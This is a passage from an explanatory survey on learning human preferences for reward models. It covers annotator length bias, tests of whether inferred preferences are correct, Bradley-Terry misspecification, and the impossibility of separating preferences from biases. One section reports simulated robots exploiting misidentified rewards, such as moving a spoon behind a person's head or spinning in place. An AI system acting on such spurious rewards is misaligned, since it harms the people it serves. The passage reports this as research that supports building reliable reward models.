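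Ng and colleagues' result for unmeasured biases assumes that raters share no illegitimate factor. That assumption is false if annotators paid by the task all skim. The experiments don't test it, because they cover only biases the researchers could measure.

PrefPalette comes closest to a psychological theory, and one part of that theory has some support. Weighting the attributes by context predicted votes 0.9 points better than adding the attribute scores to the text. But the votes were on Reddit comments, mostly written by people, and what a crowd likes may not show how any one reader decides. Li and colleagues also suggest that paid annotators favour respectable answers. They illustrate this with a recommendation of *Planet Earth* being chosen over one of *Love Island*, but do not compare annotators' choices with votes on the same answers. They also did not have people directly check the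 attributes that their models learned.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues tested a psychological idea on comparisons of chatbot answers, but response times did not improve their reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test their named dimensions on people's choices between such answers, and De Peuter's simulated chooser cannot represent a hurried reader who judges by length, because it has no step for reading. The right remedy depends on whether real annotators behave like that reader. If they do, giving them more time to read might reduce the length bias before any reward model learns it. If they instead choose longer answers because they value detail, more time would leave the bias in place, and penalizing length would work against their preferences.

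## Testing whether the prior recovered preferences

A model can predict choices well and still be wrong about why people made them. Suppose an annotator compares pairs of chatbot answers and always picks the better one, which is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A model that uses only length will correctly predict 90% of her held-out choices, even though length never influenced them.

After adding a psychological prior, a researcher can test it in five steps: comparing it with strong baselines, plotting accuracy against the amount of data, recovering known preferences from simulated choosers, checking the result against a second measure of preference, and testing on pairs where the longer option is not the better one.

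### Baselines that differ only in the prior

The competing model should have the same features, about as many adjustable parameters and as much tuning, because a difference in any of these could also produce a gain. The ten named film dimensions of Wojtowicz and colleagues easily beat random directions but only tied with principal components. A scrambled prior is another useful control. For example, if a heavy penalty on length improves predictions, the researcher should try an equally heavy penalty on an arbitrary feature. If that helps as much, the gain came from the stronger penalty rather than from a better theory of the annotator.

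In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a learner should assume how people err or learn this from data. They simulated 12 kinds of walker in small grid worlds. One always took the best route, five had biases such as giving in to temptation or looking only a few steps ahead, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The learner had to infer what each square was worth to the walker. All the versions of the learner in the table modeled the walker with the same kind of neural network and differed only in how they trained it. The score is the share of the maximum reward that someone would earn by acting on the inferred values.

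| The learner's model of the walker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes the best route | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy choices that favour better moves | 79.7% |
| Starts from the best route, then learns from the walkers | 86.4% |
| Learns from walkers whose values it knows | 89.5% |

Learning does better in this like-for-like comparison, but the network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact calculation that assumed walkers take the best route. It beat the model in the last row for all six walkers without noise, even though five of those walkers were biased. With noisy walkers it was usually worse, and for two of them its score fell to 9%. The like-for-like comparison tests whether learning helps, but deciding whether to use the method yet also requires comparing it with the best existing one.

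### Accuracy against the amount of data

Pretraining on BEAST more than halved the error on choices13k with about 100 training pairs but made almost no difference with 10,400, so a comparison at only one of these sizes would have been misleading. The choice of test pairs matters just as much as the number of training pairs.

Suppose the learner fits one weight to quality and one to length, with equal penalties on the two weights, and the options always differ by the same amount on each attribute. Until the learner sees a pair where quality and length conflict, it gives them equal weight and has to guess on such pairs. If the annotator makes no errors, one conflicting pair is enough for the learner to give quality more weight. The chance of seeing none in n choices is 0.9^n, which gives the following average accuracy.

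| Choices seen | Ordinary pairs | Pairs where quality and length conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 98% | 83% |
| 20 | 99% | 94% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

A learner with a heavier penalty on length scores 100% from the first choice. After ten choices, the prior therefore raises accuracy by 17 percentage points on conflicting pairs but by less than two on ordinary ones, where a researcher could easily mistake the gain for noise. A prior that wrongly favoured length would be almost as hard to notice. Before the first conflict appears, a learner with that prior would get every conflicting pair wrong but still score 90% on ordinary pairs, compared with 95% for a learner with equal penalties.

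With richer models, more data of the same kind may not help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on 200 to 2,000 comparisons and tested them in conditions unlike the training data. Ordinary methods improved a little and then stopped, which the paper attributes to extra samples reinforcing their reliance on spurious features. The paper's method, which also learns from people's stated reasons, kept improving and still worked when 75% of the reasons were missing. If accuracy levels off early on unusual pairs but stays high on ordinary ones, that is a warning sign that the model relies on spurious features.

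### Known preferences from simulated choosers

In a parameter recovery test, the researcher picks some preferences, simulates choices from them and checks whether the model recovers them. Failure is usually more informative than success, because a method that can't recover preferences from simulated people who follow its theory is unlikely to recover them from real people. Success only shows that the method works when the theory is true and the data are sufficient.

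The simulated choosers should therefore include some whose choices violate the theory. The two-stage model of kidney choices did well on choosers with thresholds but lost its advantage on a chooser who tallied. In the annotator example, it would be useful to add one simulated annotator who enjoys length, one who guesses from length when tired, and one whose weights change with the options on offer.

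It is important to compare the inferred preferences themselves, because a learner can predict choices well and still get the preferences wrong. One version of Shah and colleagues' learner fitted the walker's values and its way of planning together, without assuming that the walker planned well. This version predicted 72% of the moves of the walker that always took the best route, in grids with the same values but rearranged walls. That was more than any other version, but acting on its inferred values earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The version that began by assuming good planning predicted only 64% of the moves, but acting on its inferred values earned 88.5% of the maximum reward.

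Simulation also removes a problem with real data, where some unmeasured trait may influence both what people ask and which answers they like. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gave its models explicit access to each user's objectives, but acknowledges that nobody can observe these directly outside an experiment.

### A second measure of the same preference

With real people, the closest substitute for knowing their true preferences is a different kind of evidence about what they value. De Peuter and colleagues used people's rankings of larger sets of voting districts. The model that best matched these rankings was not the best at predicting choices between pairs. Researchers could also ask people to rate options one at a time, choose again after a day, or say which answers they were glad to have read.

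The second measure is useful only if it doesn't share the suspected fault of the first. An annotator who skims will favour long answers whether she compares two or ranks six. If the concern is skimming, the second measure should allow her more time or include a fact-check by someone else. If both judgements are hurried, their agreement shows little more than consistency.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices are not enough to identify correlations in preferences, such as a tendency for people who like one answer to like another as well, but that asking people for the best of three options is enough. A model fitted to pairs could therefore pass every test on pairs and still get these correlations wrong, which testing it on best-of-three choices could reveal.

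### Pairs where quality and length disagree

The last test removes the correlation between quality and length that made the wrong model look right. It uses a balanced set, in which the better answer is also the longer one in half of the pairs. The table gives the accuracy of four models of the annotator who always picks the better answer.

| What the model favours | Ordinary pairs | Balanced set | Conflicting pairs only |
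|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Longer answers | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Quality and length equally | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Shorter answers | 10% | 50% | 100% |

The model that favours longer answers drops from 90% to zero on the conflicting pairs, where the better answer is always the shorter one. These pairs are not enough on their own, because a model that rewards brevity gets every one right (last row). Testing on the balanced set reveals both biases.

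Conflicting pairs also distinguish the models more efficiently. If the annotator errs on 20% of all pairs, the quality model scores 80% on ordinary pairs and the length model 74%. On conflicting pairs, they score 80% and 20%. The models' predictions differ only on conflicting pairs, which make up 10% of ordinary pairs in this example, so ten conflicting pairs are as informative as 100 ordinary ones.

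To build such a set, the researcher has to select pairs by their attributes, never by the annotator's choices. Selecting by choices can make an accurate model look biased, as it could in *BiasReducer*. Selecting by attributes requires either a separate judgement of quality or answers edited only to add padding. Even then, the test covers only the confounds the researcher thought of. A model could score 100% on every set in the table by rewarding confident wording, if the more confident answer in each pair happened to be the better one.

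When a model fails, training it on the same kind of pair can help repair it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties, which are pairs whose two options count as equally good. For example, training on two answers of equal quality but different length pushes the weight on length towards zero. The paper cites a finding by Moya and colleagues that ties reduce reliance on spurious features overall, and it adds a way to pick the ties that most influence that reliance. After the repair, the researcher needs new test pairs with other confounds, because the model is now expected to succeed on pairs like those used in the repair.

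### Accurate reward models and useless robots

The classic demonstration is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which trained reward models for three simulated robots. One had to reach a target, one feed a person, and one scratch an itch on a person's arm. A computer generated the preferences from a known reward, so the researchers could check the results exactly. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, and a robot then trained on its scores.

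| Task | Held-out accuracy of the reward model | Success when trained on it | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to assign higher reward to a smaller signed distance, which turns negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement had been weakly correlated with high reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

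Tien and colleagues ruled out poor training of the robots as the cause of these failures. The learned reward gave the spinning robot 45 points and the robot trained on the true reward only 3, so it favoured the worse behaviour. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this because the test recordings resembled the training recordings, and neither contained much spinning.

The causes are familiar from preference learning with people. Removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, and adding a reward-model feature that recorded a successful scratch did the same for the scratching robot. Leaving the food out of the reward model's input reduced the feeding robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. Noise in the preferences also made the robots perform worse, even though held-out accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced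 worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

The study shows that such failures can happen even with plentiful data and no human inconsistency, but because the preferences were synthetic, it can't show how often human data cause them. This is another reason to test the trained system as well as the reward model, as Lamparth and colleagues advise for chatbots.

### When Bradley-Terry is false

A good prior over weights can't correct a wrong assumption about how utilities turn into choices. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices among 16 items, then altered the choice probabilities so that no set of utilities could produce them under the Bradley-Terry model. The change left the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities were about as close to that approximation as they were with unaltered data, but the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage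 points on average, compared with 2.8 for unaltered data. More data made the estimate of the approximation more precise but did not remove the approximation's own error.

It can even put the options in the wrong order. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that people notice some differences more easily than others:

log-odds of choosing a over b = default + attention × (u(a) − u(b)).

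The default covers influences such as the order of the answers, and the attention term can differ from pair to pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C are both tables, so readers easily see which is better and choose B over C 80% of the time. A is dense prose that few people read closely, so readers choose it over B or C only 55% of the time.

The majority choice is correct for every pair, but when each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 110 times in total and B wins 125, so the fit ranks B first. It gives B a 55% chance of beating A, although A beats B 55% of the time.

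Xing tests this by checking whether the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Here they add up to 0.20 + 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.39. In votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, Xing found departures from zero too large to be sampling noise. That rules out a single score for each model. Uneven attention could cause such departures, but so could pooling voters with different tastes or having voters who tally.

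Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the prior recovered preferences either. If everyone favours a familiar format by a fixed amount, the sums are zero and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but the utilities include the format's advantage. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't, in general, separate reward, attention and defaults. For example, a 50–50 split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains an error nobody noticed.

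How the pairs were produced can also help show whether the Bradley-Terry model fits. Pukdee and colleagues show that it does if the winning and losing answers to each question are generated independently. They warn that the model may be wrong when someone produces the better answer by editing the worse one. Methods that use language models to rewrite answers create such pairs.

### What a wrong model of the chooser costs

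No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred preferences grow as errors in the model grow. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both discouraging and encouraging results.

If actions can vary continuously, then for any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible chooser who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred preferences are badly wrong. The squared error in this worst case is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this chooser by changing its behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. A chooser with one unusual preference becomes far more likely to take those actions, but otherwise behaves almost the same. The assumed model doesn't include this change, so using it to interpret the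 data leads to a different preference.

Real people are unlikely to be so conveniently perverse. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if strengthening a preference has made an action less likely, strengthening it further can't make that action more likely again. Then

average squared error in preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error of the chooser model.

The chooser model's error is a standard measure of how far its probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on preferences. Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the bound.

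In simulations with short-sighted choosers and choosers with false beliefs, the error in the inferred preferences grew steadily with the error in the model of the chooser. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a network to imitate them. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as the assumed model moved from perfect play towards the imitated play.

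This evidence is encouraging but limited. The learner inferred only one number, and the assumed model moved straight towards the right answer, whereas a psychologist's next theory may be wrong in a new direction. Log-concavity also fails in some simple navigation problems, and Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound there could give terrible results without the user knowing it.

A small error may do little harm, but ignoring a bias altogether is often a larger one. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew the chooser's bias with one that always assumed noisy rational choice. The wrong assumption distorted the inferred preferences far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. The learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be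 worth nearly as much as the distant one.

### Preferences that no choice can tell apart

The tests so far have assumed some way of getting from preferences to choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), whose 2018 version proved that behaviour can't separate preferences from biases, drops this assumption. It supposes that the learner already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The learner then looks for a reward function and a planner that together produce this behaviour. The reward function specifies what the person values, and the planner turns any reward function into actions.

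Many pairs fit perfectly. Three are easy to construct for the annotator who always picks the better answer.

- *A perfect maximiser.* Each choice she makes is worth 1 to her and each alternative 0, and she always takes the most valuable option.
- *A perfect minimiser.* Each choice she makes is worth −1 and each alternative 0, and she always takes the least valuable option.
- *An indifferent chooser.* Nothing is worth anything to her, and her planner picks the better answer whatever the reward.

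Any reward function can be paired with a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. All these pairs also make the same predictions in new situations, so neither the balanced set nor any other set of choices can separate them. Whatever an assistant does, its loss will be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given that program for any pair that fits, a few more instructions can apply its planner to its reward to generate the behaviour. A few more can define a new reward, which assigns 1 to whatever that behaviour does, and a new planner, which picks the action with the highest reward. The perfect maximiser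 is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits, and similar steps give the other two. Simplicity can't even settle the sign of the reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes hardly any extra code.

The right pair is probably more complex than these, because it has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it, since nobody has formally defined the right pair. The proof also depends on a programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Even with these limitations, simplicity still fails as a method, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

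### Assumptions that narrow the field

Preference learning can still work despite this result, but the learner needs an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value more. This excludes the perfect minimiser, who always chooses what they value least.

Psychology can supply more specific assumptions, such as the hyperbolic discounting in Evans and colleagues' model of temptation, but applying the wrong one can mislead the learner. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The common tendency to underestimate how long work will take explains this well. A learner that models only temptation might wrongly infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

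Researchers can also study people's mistakes in cases where the goal is already known. In paid choices between gambles, they can safely assume that people want more money, so the rate at which people pick a dominated gamble measures their carelessness. Similarly, the most successful version of Shah and colleagues' learner first saw 7,000 examples with known values, then inferred the values in 1,000 others. This approach assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both settings, but someone careless about a few dollars may be careful in a decision about a kidney. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, because people may have different habits for different tasks.

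A learner without any cases where preferences are known can start by assuming that people are roughly good at getting what they want, then learn from data how they fall short. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, starting from this assumption raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%. Learning from the data also helped, since the same network scored only 67.0% when it stopped at the assumption of perfect planning. But the simulated walkers were mostly competent, so the starting assumption was close to true.

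### Anchoring or taste

People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour.

Someone watches a film scene in which a wheel stops at either £0.01 or £100, then says how much she would pay for a bar of chocolate. She offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. Another time, the scene reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and she offers £1 without nuts and £3 with them. Her offers follow the same pattern both times, but almost everyone would attribute the first to anchoring bias and the second to a preference for nuts.

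Observing her thoughts would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Suppose that when she asks herself what the bar is worth, she considers the nuts and never the wheel, but the wheel still sways her answer. We can call the wheel's influence a bias only if we assume that her preferences include only what she treats as relevant. Most people would accept that rule, but we couldn't establish it by observing her thoughts or her spending. The same rule would count the nuts' influence as the bias if she treated the wheel as relevant and didn't notice the nuts swaying her.

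People don't give a fixed answer when asked which influences on their choices are biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The annotator may likewise judge her fondness for long answers differently depending on what she has just read. She may call it laziness after seeing a padded answer, and thoroughness after seeing a short one that left something out. A researcher who labels length as spurious has chosen one of these judgments, and should tell the people whose preferences the model is meant to describe.
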